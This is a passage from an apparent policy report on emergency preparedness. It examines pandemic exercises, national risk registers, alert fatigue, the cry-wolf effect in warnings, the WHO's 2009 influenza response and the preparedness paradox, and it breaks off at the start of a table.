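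The US health department's Crimson Contagion exercise, which ran from January to August 2019, involved federal agencies, twelve states and many hospitals. In the scenario, a new influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. According to a draft report that the *New York Times* obtained in March 2020, participants were unsure which agency was in charge, lacked a clear source of emergency money, and could not readily replace masks and other supplies because so few were made in the United States. COVID-19 reached the country about five months after the main part of the exercise. The national stockpile then held about 1% of the masks that the health department thought a severe pandemic would require, and in March the White House moved coordination of the response from the health department to FEMA. Participants had correctly identified the problems, but there was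 almost no time to fix them. Building a factory or a stockpile takes years, and although agencies can decide who is in charge more quickly, they had not done so.

British officials had longer to prepare. In February 2016, they discussed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. They asked for a paper comparing quarantine with self-isolation for people exposed to the virus, a tool for collecting data from those people, and a study of South Korea's response to its own outbreak. The report on the exercise became public only in 2021, through a doctor's freedom of information request. At the start of 2020, Britain had no plan for quarantine or contact tracing on the scale COVID-19 required.

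Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with about 950 participants and an influenza pandemic as its scenario. Its organisers concluded that British plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and recorded 22 detailed lessons. Ministers then set up a board to run a year-long programme of work. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal drew staff away from this work, and the public inquiry heard that only eight of the 22 lessons had been fully dealt with when COVID-19 arrived. The board did produce a draft emergency bill, which officials adapted for the new disease and Parliament passed within a week in March 2020 as the Coronavirus Act. But the official scenario was still influenza, and the inquiry criticised the government for preparing too narrowly.

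South Korea provides the closest match between an exercise and an event. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen specialists at the country's disease control agency worked through a scenario in which a Korean family fell ill with an unexplained pneumonia after a trip to China. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the team had developed ways to identify the pathogen and test for it. Lee Sang-won, a participant, said this saved a great deal of time when the first real case appeared on 20 January. A week later, the agency asked manufacturers to produce test kits, and regulators approved the first in early February.

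The exercise cannot explain most of South Korea's early success. After MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed the law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency and investigators could trace contacts more easily. It also trained more investigators. The country needed these changes to quickly use the testing procedure that came out of the December meeting. Even without the meeting, it would probably have responded well, though somewhat more slowly.

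### Clarke and the symbolic plan

Some plans never improve anyone's ability to respond, and the American sociologist Lee Clarke argued that this is often because they serve another purpose. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he called such plans "fantasy documents" and studied examples for large oil spills, for evacuating the area around a nuclear power station on Long Island, and for protecting civilians in a nuclear war. The organisations that wrote them had little relevant experience and could not know whether the plans would work. They wrote them because regulators and the public expected an answer, and because a detailed document made an uncontrollable uncertainty look like a manageable risk.

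Planners may sincerely believe in an unrealistic plan, because they often persuade themselves by comparing the unknown event with a familiar one. Supporters of the Long Island plan, for instance, compared an evacuation after a nuclear accident to heavy commuter traffic. In Alaska, oil companies promised in their plan for a very large spill that help would arrive within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the barge that carried the equipment was out of service and took more than ten hours to reach the ship.

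Clarke's account fits some parts of these cases well. The Louisiana transport department's duty existed only on paper. In the 2025 register, the British government claimed "comprehensive plans to build resilience to specific risks", but Pat McFadden, the responsible minister, conceded in his foreword that COVID-19 and the Grenfell Tower fire had shown that the country was less prepared than it should have been. Britain's influenza plan also relied on the kind of comparison Clarke describes, since officials assumed it would overlap considerably with what any other respiratory disease required.

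The exercises fit Clarke's theory badly. A document meant to reassure people would not estimate 60,000 deaths or conclude that the national plans are inadequate. The organisers of Pam, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion looked for weaknesses and found them. The British and American governments kept the most worrying findings private, so the public saw the plans but not the results of testing them. But ordinary causes, such as a small travel budget or a transfer of staff to Brexit planning, are enough to explain the failure to act on those findings. Clarke's theory is also hard to refute before an event happens, because a sound plan and a fantasy look alike until then. An exercise in which the plan is allowed to fail is one of the few ways to tell them apart in advance.

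### What the acted-on lessons had in common

The lessons that proved useful were mostly ones a small group could carry out with its existing staff and authority. The Korean laboratory team wrote its own testing procedure, British lawyers drafted a bill, and Louisiana's health planners worked out where to treat evacuees. Enlarging a mask stockpile or preparing a national quarantine system would have taken years of spending and the agreement of several ministries, and neither was done.

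Naming an owner was not enough, as the case of Louisiana's transport department shows. A deadline was not enough either, because the British board had a one-year programme but lost its staff to a more urgent task. Money mattered a great deal, though the amount missing in Pam was tiny. Recent experience of a similar event also helped. South Korea's legal changes followed MERS and Louisiana's traffic scheme followed Ivan, which suggests that a near miss may move governments to act more reliably than an imagined disaster.

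The case for repeating drills is plausible but less well supported. A second exercise would have shown British ministers how many of the lessons from Cygnus had not been implemented. Their next national pandemic exercise, however, was PEGASUS, in 2025. PEGASUS contributed to the pandemic strategy of March 2026, and the government plans to publish a full report in the winter. A further exercise on the same tasks would show whether the changes had worked.

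People remember Pam and the Korean exercise because something similar happened soon afterwards, while hundreds of exercises for events that never happened have left no such record. Countries that learned from their drills may also have had better institutions to begin with. Five exercises chosen this way can suggest which conditions matter, but they cannot show how often a drill improves a response.

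### Reviews of the research on exercises

Systematic reviews avoid the problem of picking memorable cases, but they have found little strong evidence. For *Where is the evidence for emergency planning*, a 2012 review in *BMC Public Health*, Kirsty Challen and colleagues searched the academic literature and British official documents. They judged 1,603 academic publications relevant. Of these, 27% were commentaries or editorials and 22% were reports of particular events, and the search found only two randomised trials. Of the relevant official documents, 76% were event reports. Very few publications of either kind dealt with analysing hazards or assessing capabilities, the parts of planning that a risk register is meant to support.

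Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health emergency exercises in the *International Journal of Disaster Risk Reduction* in 2017. Participants commonly reported that they understood their plans and roles better and felt more confident, and the exercises were good at exposing gaps. The studies offered much less evidence on whether organisations fixed those gaps or did better in a real emergency. Greater confidence is an ambiguous result, as it was for scenario planning.

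Skryabina and another group of colleagues came closer to a test in 2020 by studying health staff who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in exercises beforehand reported feeling better prepared. This evidence comes from a real emergency, but it relies on self-reports made afterwards, and people who attend exercises may be more experienced or more interested in emergencies than their colleagues. The finding also concerns practice in treating mass casualties, which would have been just as useful after a train crash.

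## What happens when the list is long

National risk lists tend to grow. The Cabinet Office listed 89 risks in the 2023 edition of the UK register and 95 in the 2026 edition. Officials added seven in 2026, according to Defence Online, including cyber attacks on police systems and interference in the democratic process, so they must also have merged, dropped or recounted at least one older entry. Since July 2025 they have kept slower dangers, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, on a separate list of 26, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). Some of the growth may reflect greater openness. The UK Government promised in its *Foreword* to the 2023 edition to be "more open than ever", and officials may have been assessing some of the newly published risks in private for years.

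A longer list leaves planners less time for each risk. Suppose a team has 400 planning days a year and needs 20 days to write a usable plan. If its list has 10 risks, it can spend 40 days on each, enough for a plan and some practice. If the list has 100 risks and the team divides its time equally, each gets four days, and the team finishes the year without one usable plan. Few teams would choose to divide their time so evenly, but a rule that every entry must have a plan pushes them toward doing so.

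The team can avoid this by ranking the entries. If it takes a day to assess each of the 100 risks, 300 days remain, enough for 15 plans at 20 days each. The team with the short list needs 10 days for assessment and 200 for its 10 plans, which leaves 190 days for drills. The longer list therefore produces more plans, chosen from more risks, but leaves no time to test them. Which list is better depends on how well the team ranks the risks and whether the short list left out anything important.

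### Alert fatigue in hospitals

The example assumes that planners give every entry their full attention until they run out of days. But attention to each entry may fall as a list grows or is repeated, an effect called list fatigue in this report. The best measurements of a similar effect come from medicine, because hospital software records how staff respond to each warning.

When a doctor opens a patient's record, the software may show reminders, for example that the patient is due a vaccine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers almost 1.3 million reminders shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 a year and accepted about a fifth of them. For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting a given reminder was 30% lower. It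 was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

If the extra reminders caused the fall in acceptance, a longer list can reduce total action as well as the attention to each item. A clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6. With five reminders, her acceptance rate would fall to just under 10%, and she would act on about 0.5.

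Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for alert fatigue: that people have too much to sort through at once, and that they grow used to a warning and stop noticing it. The results favoured overload. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not fall steadily over time, except perhaps for a flu vaccine reminder, which probably became less relevant as the season went on. However, the researchers could follow only six new reminders, and they cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. If overload is the main problem, planners should shorten what people have to consider at one time, since rewording a familiar entry would do little.

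The study was observational, and the researchers could not tell sensible refusals from careless ones. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review published in October 2026, warns against treating every dismissed alert as a sign of fatigue, because the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may have a good reason to ignore it.

Hospitals have also tried removing alerts. The 2025 review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre cut the number by 75%, and staff accepted the new system more readily. Another 2025 study, *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, found that 55% of the doctors surveyed admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. Removing about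 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what doctors prescribed. The deleted alerts had apparently had little effect on prescribing, but there was no sign that doctors then made better use of the remaining ones.

Emergency messages are closer to planners' work. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013) sent occasional public health messages to doctors, pharmacists, vets and other health workers around Seattle, then phoned them five to ten days later to ask what they remembered. Each additional message per week from the local health department was associated with 41% lower odds of recalling the study's message. For someone with a 60% chance of remembering, that would lower the chance to about 47%. The estimate is imprecise, and the plausible reduction in odds ranges from 13% to 61%. The researchers also did not randomly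 assign the number of messages, which depended partly on which mailing lists people had joined, so those who received more messages may have differed in other ways.

A risk register is less demanding than any of these systems because it does not interrupt a consultation, and an official can take a week to read it. Planners can therefore infer little from the size of the hospital effects about how much attention a ninety-sixth entry would take. Overload is more likely when people have to judge many entries in one sitting, as in a ministerial briefing or a workshop where a small council team scores every national scenario.

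### Risk lists in company reports

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also publish long lists of dangers. Their annual reports to the regulator have a section on risk factors, which smaller companies may omit. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in 2017 that annual reports had grown markedly since 1996, and that three topics, including risk factors, accounted for almost all of the growth. In 2018 the retailer Sears Hometown described its risks in 11,844 words over 19 pages.

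Few people seem to read these reports closely. On average, investors opened a company's annual report on the regulator's website only about 28 times in the two days around its filing. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen reported in 2020 that companies that substantially changed the wording of their reports later had lower stock returns than companies that mostly repeated the previous year's text. Share prices did not react when the changed reports came out, so investors had apparently missed useful information in long, repetitive documents.

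The lists also mostly missed the largest shock of the period. Fewer than 21% of 2,427 companies used a word such as "pandemic", "epidemic" or "influenza virus" in the risk section of their 2018 filings. The count excluded health companies, which might use such words to describe their business. Southwest Airlines warned of fires, floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, terrorism and computer viruses, but not of an infectious disease that would stop people flying. The share was similar among the more than 3,400 reports filed in 2019 that Keno Theile, Kai Hoberg and Alexander Himme examined. KLU's *COVID-19 Paper*, a summary by their university in Hamburg, says 19% of the reports warned of a pandemic.

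Little evidence suggests that the companies that did name a pandemic fared better. According to KLU, their share prices were more volatile in the first half of 2020, falling further on bad news, such as the American ban on travel from Europe, and rising further on good news, such as the two-trillion-dollar stimulus. Theile, Hoberg and Singhal (2021), in *Are Disclosures of Pandemics as a Source of Risk Informative?*, estimated that the pandemic raised the volatility of 792 such companies by a median of 6% to 10% over the level otherwise expected.

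Companies probably named a pandemic because they were exposed to one. Three quarters of restaurant and hotel companies did so, compared with fewer than 6% of oil companies. Even so, oil shares then fell by almost 60%, partly because of a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia. Across industries, the share of companies that named a pandemic had a correlation of only 0.14 with returns in February and March 2020. With fewer than fifty industries, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

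The long lists still contained useful information. *Firm-Level Risk Exposures and Stock Returns in the Wake of COVID-19* reports that software could use risk sections written before the pandemic to help explain which shares fell on bad news about the virus. Companies with high exposure to travel, traditional retail and aircraft production did badly. A company that described its dependence on air travel had therefore given investors a useful clue about how a pandemic would affect it, whether or not it had considered one.

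Company filings are weak evidence about preparedness, because companies write risk sections largely to avoid being sued by shareholders for concealing risks. A company that mentioned pandemics in its annual report may not have bought equipment or arranged for staff to work from home. Share prices are weak evidence too, because they reflect both a company's exposure and the quality of its response. A fairer test would compare how quickly companies with similar exposure resumed work, depending on whether their internal risk registers had listed a pandemic.

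### Who reads a register

Defenders of long registers can reply that hardly anyone needs to read one in full. A health official who works on pandemics loses no time when a colleague in another department has to consider damage to gas pipelines. A new entry may add planning days, since it brings in staff who were not involved before. On this view, the team with 400 days and 100 risks is a poor model of a national government.

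According to NHS England's *Risk management*, the organisation, which runs the health service in England, uses the national register to guide its assessments of emergency preparedness. It also has shorter registers of the risks to its own organisation. In March 2026 its board questioned how preparedness work matched these shorter registers, because one of them, the strategic register, included cyber risk but not pandemics. A short list can meet an organisation's daily needs and still omit a risk that is on the national list, so it helps to compare the two.

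Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said their fatigue depended on whether alerts suited their role and came at a useful moment, as well as on how many they received. If the same is true of planners, a list of 95 entries sorted by owner may be less tiring than a list of 40 that everyone has to read.

The reply works less well for people responsible for everything. A Local Resilience Forum has to consider the whole range of emergencies in its area, often with few staff. Ministers who decide between departments' requests for money also have to consider the whole range. A long list can also make it easier for an owner to neglect an entry, since nobody at the centre can follow up closely on 95 of them.

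If a risk is cut from the list, it may have no owner. Nobody then has to write a worst-case scenario, ask what it would require or notice that the danger is growing. An owner may still fail to act, as in Louisiana, but without one nobody can be held responsible. An unnecessary entry may take a few days of work each year, while a missing one may do far more harm, so it seems better to keep the full list and shorten the part that planners work on.

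### Ranking and grouping

In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government has already reduced the 95 entries to 12 groups of "most significant" risks and then to six "spotlight" risks: a pandemic, threats from hostile states, loss of water, loss of power, terrorism and major flooding. Local priorities are similar, and all the English forums give high priority to flooding, water and power cuts, pandemics, terrorism and severe weather.

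Ranking saves time only if the important risks come out near the top, and they may not. The World Economic Forum surveys its network of experts and leaders each year and ranks global risks by their answers. Its *9 years of the Global Risks report* (2015) lists pandemics fourth by impact in 2007, when the H5N1 bird flu was causing alarm, and still in the top five in 2008. StrategicRISK's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* recounts that they then dropped out until 2015, when infectious diseases came second in the aftermath of the Ebola epidemic. By the next year they had dropped out again.

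The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), published as the coronavirus was beginning to spread, ranked infectious diseases tenth of 30 risks by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. A year later they ranked first by impact, according to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021). Survey respondents seem to have ranked the danger according to the latest outbreak, although the chance of a pandemic had probably changed much less than the ranking. A planner who prepared each year for the top five risks by impact would have included pandemics in only three of the fourteen years from 2007 to 2020.

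Emilio Granados Franco, the Forum's head of global risks, defends its record in GARP's *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*, pointing out that the 2016 report warned that Ebola would not be the last pandemic and that outbreaks would probably become more complex. That is a fair defence of the report's text, but a reader who looked only at the ranking would have missed the warning. The Forum's survey measures opinion, and the Forum cautions that its categories have changed over the years. British officials, who rank risks by scoring scenarios, kept pandemics near the top even when they were not in the news, but the country was still not ready for COVID-19.

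Planners can also group risks by their consequences. A flood, a cyber attack and a solar storm can all cut off electricity, and a hospital needs much the same generators and fuel in each case. If the 100 risks on the long list come down to 16 shared tasks, a team with 400 days can give each task 25 days, which is enough for a usable plan. The UK government maintains stockpiles and expert response teams for consequences that many emergencies share. Planners still need the full list to work out which tasks matter and to check for dangers that the shared plans would not cover.

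## Whether warnings that do not come true wear out their audience

Most events on a risk register will not happen while its readers are still in their jobs. Many emergency managers worry that these readers may respond less to later warnings. Researchers call this weaker response the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that his neighbours stay at home when a real wolf comes.

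The boy who cried wolf gave warnings, but most entries in a risk register are listings. Officials who list an event claim that it could happen, usually without giving a date, while those who warn of it claim that it is about to happen and ask people to act now. A warning is a false alarm if the event does not come, but an official who lists an event at 1% a year can be right even if it does not happen for decades.

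### A sound list after ten years

Suppose a list has 50 independent entries, each with a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance that at least one happens in a given year is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Over ten years, at least one is almost certain to happen, but each entry has a 90% chance of not happening, so about 45 of the 50 will not have happened. It would take about 69 years for half of them to happen.

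Someone who follows the whole list will therefore see about five serious emergencies in a decade, all of them named in advance. An official responsible for a single entry will probably see none, and may conclude that the compilers exaggerated. The compilers would have been wrong only if none of the 50 emergencies happened, and if their probabilities are right, the chance of that in ten years is below 1%. Real emergencies are less independent than this calculation assumes, since a storm can bring both floods and power cuts, so decades without any are somewhat more common. People also prevent some emergencies by acting in time.

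### When people hear a listing as a warning

American forecasters use different words for the two kinds of statement. They issue a tornado watch when conditions over a wide area could produce tornadoes in the next few hours, and a tornado warning when someone has seen a tornado or radar shows signs of one. A watch is close to a listing of what could happen. Many people seem to miss the difference. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites research by William Donner and colleagues in which residents of the southern United States counted a watch, warning or siren as a false alarm if no tornado clearly appeared.

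People also disagree about what makes an alarm false. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people in counties where forecasters had just issued a tornado warning or a tornado had struck, and asked them to define "false alarm". About 41% described an event that did not turn out as forecasters had reasonably predicted. Another 35% described an alarm that nobody had good reason to raise, and a few of these talked of forecasters lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction. When people in the 35% group call a warning a false alarm, they are criticizing the forecaster, even if the warning was justified.

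Research on Australian bushfires comes closest to showing that listing dangers can by itself tire people. According to Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, Brenda Mackie found in her doctoral research that warning fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell. She connected this with winter media reports about the coming season, which reached people before the official warnings did. General talk about possible fires had apparently worn people out before anyone asked them to do anything. But those reports were frequent and concerned a danger that residents faced every year. Few members of the public read a national risk register, so planners and ministers are more likely than the public to tire of one.

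### The cost-loss rule

Even people who resent every unfulfilled warning may be better off with a lot of them. Suppose a council can move people and their belongings off a riverside estate for £100,000, and that doing so would avoid £2 million of loss if the river flooded. The cost-loss rule, which weather forecasters use to decide when a precaution is worthwhile, is to act when the probability of the event, p, exceeds the cost of acting, C, divided by the loss that acting would avoid, L:

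p > C / L = £100,000 / £2,000,000 = 5%

If the council evacuates each time forecasters put the chance of a flood at 10%, nine in ten evacuations will be false alarms. Ten evacuations cost £1 million and avoid £2 million of loss on average, so the council still comes out £1 million ahead. A council that waited for a 50% chance would ignore all ten forecasts and avoid complaints about needless evacuations, but it would be £1 million worse off.

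L includes only the loss that people can avoid by acting. Wildavsky's case of a foreseeable danger with no remedy is the extreme one, because L is then zero and acting is not justified at any probability.

Taking shelter from a tornado costs each person little, but the total for a country is large. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. That is about $11.50 an hour, or roughly $6 for half an hour in a basement. If sheltering avoids $100,000 of expected harm when a tornado hits the house (say, a 1% chance of saving a life valued at $10 million), it is worth the time whenever the chance of a hit exceeds about 1 in 17,000. Forecasters have since cut the national cost by drawing warnings around individual storms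 instead of whole counties.

The rule also covers standing preparations for a listed event. If a stockpile would prevent £500 million in losses in an event with a 1% chance a year, it is worth up to £5 million a year, even though there is a 90% chance that it will go unused for ten years.

In this simple form, the rule leaves out how one warning affects the response to the next. If false alarms lead half the residents of the estate to stay at home, the ten evacuations avoid only £1 million of loss. If the council still has to pay for the buses, shelters and road closures, it gains nothing. Whether officials should tolerate a high rate of false alarms therefore depends partly on the size of the cry-wolf effect.

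### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the best-known early experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less, judged by physical signs such as heart rate. In some experiments, volunteers received three successive warnings before the shock was due and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began, which led Breznitz to try limiting the time they had to decide. He also studied how the stated probability of the threat affected the response, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restored trust.

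A person who is less afraid may still go down to the basement. Laboratory volunteers also have only the experimenter's word for the danger, while a homeowner can look at the sky, ring a neighbour or turn on the television.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested how false alarms affect decisions. In a simulation, participants decided each evening whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast of the overnight low temperature and a computer's advice. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often the computer recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. A high rate of these false alarms made decisions worse, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice.

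Others have read this result in opposite ways. Lim and colleagues cite it as strong evidence against a false-alarm effect. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the press release about the experiment, reports 354 participants and calls the effect significant but moderate. Both readings are defensible, since the first concerns small improvements in accuracy and the second concerns large differences. LeClerc and Joslyn also found that participants followed the advice more often, and decided better, when the forecast included the probability of freezing. Someone who hears "30%" and then sees no ice has no reason to think the forecaster was wrong. The UK register already gives likelihood scores, so its compilers would only have to add how often such events should fail to happen.

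### Tornado warnings and hurricane evacuations

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies between places, so economists and sociologists have used them to test whether false alarms weaken people's response to warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. They allowed for the strength of each tornado, the length of advance warning and other factors. Deaths matter more than answers to a questionnaire, but Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also have tornadoes that are harder to see or houses that give less protection.

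Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done during 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, interviewing them within about a month of each event. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated that someone with a 60% chance of acting in one county would have about a 50% chance in a county with a false-alarm rate 20 percentage points higher. They rightly urge caution about this result. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part, and there were only 17 events, so a few unusual counties could have produced the pattern.

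Lim and colleagues later surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States online and found no such effect. Neither the false-alarm rate in a respondent's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they had sheltered. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken action, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also notice when they prove false. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, but 38% said they would second-guess them. The question was hypothetical, and people may overstate how sensibly they would behave.

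The best-known hurricane study also found little sign of the effect. In 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter sent interviewers to supermarkets and discount stores less than two weeks after Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42% of those interviewed had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. Fran was stronger, so the first false alarm may still have done some harm, but too little to outweigh the greater danger. About three-quarters of people had made the same choice both times. Of the 21% who said they would stay for the next hurricane, most thought their homes were safe and only a few blamed earlier false alarms. In this group, 81% had stayed for both Bertha and Fran.

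When Dow and Cutter asked people which source was most reliable, 15% to 18% named the Weather Channel and only 6% to 8% the governor's office. Fewer than 2% of those who were undecided about the next storm said their choice would depend on an official order. Dow concluded that officials had lost a good deal of credibility, although the interviewers had not measured trust before Bertha. People still acted on the danger, but they now used television to judge it for themselves. That would be harder to do with a new virus or a cyberattack.

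### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whether the actual or the perceived rate of false alarms matters. Trainor and colleagues found that 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although most of them lived where more than half of warnings were false. Lim and colleagues' respondents guessed 39% on average, while the true figure in their counties averaged about 87%. People's estimates did not track the real rate closely in either survey. If false alarms made people consciously distrust warnings, the effect should appear in these estimates, and it mostly does not. The true rate might still predict behaviour, either because people form a habit of ignoring sirens without counting false alarms or because the rate reflects some other difference between counties.

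The effect of a false alarm also depends on why it was false. The magazine Nautilus describes Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, where the evacuation siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said that she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real. No danger prompted these alarms, so residents learned only that the siren was unreliable. When a hurricane narrowly misses an area and floods the next state, people who were warned can see on television that the forecasters had good reason to warn them.

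In experiments published in 2012, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more complacent when they heard a near miss described as a disaster that had not occurred, and more careful when the description showed how close the disaster had come. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning, at least after a single false alarm. Repeated false alarms are more damaging. Trainor and colleagues note that American forecasters broadcast tornado warnings widely but have no official way to tell the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why.

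In 2022, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani built a computer model of flood warnings in which false alarms reduce trust in the warning system and so reduce preparation. Trust mattered more in places where levees kept floods rare than in places that flooded often. The model is simplified, but this result suggests that the cry-wolf effect may be worst for dangers people seldom experience, including wild cards.

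Forecasters cannot solve the problem just by warning less often. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that American forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings without becoming more skilful. They issued fewer false alarms, but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that missed tornadoes also reduced trust in the weather service.

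### The 2009 influenza pandemic

Officials who believe strongly in the cry-wolf effect may hold back warnings that people need. *"Deaf Ears"*, a conference paper, describes how agencies may be tempted to delay a warning or play down a threat for fear of tiring the public. After 2009, many people suspected the World Health Organization (WHO) of doing this.

In June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of a new strain of H1N1 influenza. Its criteria were based on how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed, and its director-general, Margaret Chan, said she expected the pandemic to be moderate. Many people nevertheless heard "pandemic" as a forecast of mass death. In July the British government published planning figures with a reasonable worst case of up to 65,000 deaths, which newspapers put in their headlines. Officials cut the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October,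 and the final count was 457. The original figure was equivalent to an entry in a risk register, but officials published it in the middle of an outbreak, when the public was bound to hear it as a prediction.

Critics then accused the WHO of overreacting. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear, and the *British Medical Journal* reported that the WHO had not disclosed some of its expert advisers' financial ties to drug companies. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. A review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found in 2011 that the WHO had handled conflicts of interest poorly, but found no evidence that companies had influenced its decisions. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the pandemic, and researchers later estimated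 the worldwide toll in its first year at between 150,000 and 575,000. The WHO was right about the spread of the virus, but many governments had prepared for a far more severe one.

There is some evidence that the episode did damage in France. Surveys there found that the share of adults unfavourable to vaccination rose from about 9% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. The French state held about 1.7 billion protective masks in 2009, but only about 117 million surgical masks for adults when COVID-19 arrived. Ministers who had been ridiculed for overbuying had little reason to defend the stock. But worries about the new vaccine's safety also turned people against it, and officials had other reasons for running down the masks, including a 2013 decision to make employers responsible for buying some of them.

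The main evidence that the WHO itself became slower is its response to Ebola. Guinea reported its outbreak in March 2014, and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic out of control in June, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. Commentators have often blamed the delay on the WHO's embarrassment over influenza. Internal messages that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 support other explanations. Officials worried about angering the affected countries, harming their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. The WHO had also halved its budget for outbreaks and crises, largely because it was short of money.

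If the criticism of 2009 made the WHO timid, the effect did not last. In February 2016 it declared an emergency over birth defects that scientists suspected, but had not yet proved, were due to the Zika virus. It declared one over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, a month after the first report from China. An independent panel later judged that it could have done so about a week earlier. The panel was more critical of the many governments that waited through February, after the WHO had issued its highest formal alert.

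## Why successful preparation looks unnecessary afterwards

Going down to the basement doesn't affect whether a tornado warning turns out to be true, but people who read a risk register can prevent many of the events it lists or make them less harmful. If they succeed, the outcome looks the same as if the danger had never existed, and they may find it hard to justify what they spent.

### Two meanings of the prevention paradox

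Many people call this problem the prevention paradox, but the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced that term in 1981 for something else. Writing about heart disease, he observed that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk.

Suppose 10,000 people in a town each have a 5% chance of developing heart disease in the next ten years, and the other 90,000 each have a 1% chance. The high-risk group will have about 500 cases and the low-risk group about 900, so a programme for the high-risk group alone would miss most of the cases. If everyone in the low-risk group changed their diet and cut their risk by a third, they would prevent 300 cases, but 299 in every 300 people would gain nothing from the change. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes Rose's conclusion that a measure that "brings much benefit to the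 population offers little to each participating individual". *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* points out that public support for such measures may be weak for that reason. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues likewise found that, over 29 years, most dementia cases arose among people at normal risk, and most people at high risk did not develop the disease.

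The phrase "prevention paradox" took on a second meaning during COVID-19. In April 2020 the German virologist Christian Drosten told the *Guardian* that Germans could see their hospitals were not overwhelmed and did not understand why their shops had to close. He called this the prevention paradox, and complained that people looked only at Germany and not at New York or Spain. "Preparedness paradox" is a better name for this effect, in which successful preparation makes the threat look exaggerated afterwards.

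In Rose's paradox, the benefit is spread so thinly that few participants gain from it. In the preparedness paradox, the benefit may be enormous, but nobody can see it because the harm did not occur. Both can apply to a risk register. Most of its plans will go unused for decades, even if the whole set is worth having, and people may not credit a plan that does prevent a disaster.

### Three explanations for a quiet outcome

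Officials list an event, an organisation spends money preparing for it, and the disaster does not happen. People then ask whether the threat was ever real. There may have been no threat, the country may have been lucky, or the preparations may have worked.

An invented example shows how much each explanation can account for. In it, 100 countries prepare for an event and 100 similar countries do not. The threat is real for half of each group.

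| Situation | 100 prepared countries | 100 unprepared countries |
|---|---|---|
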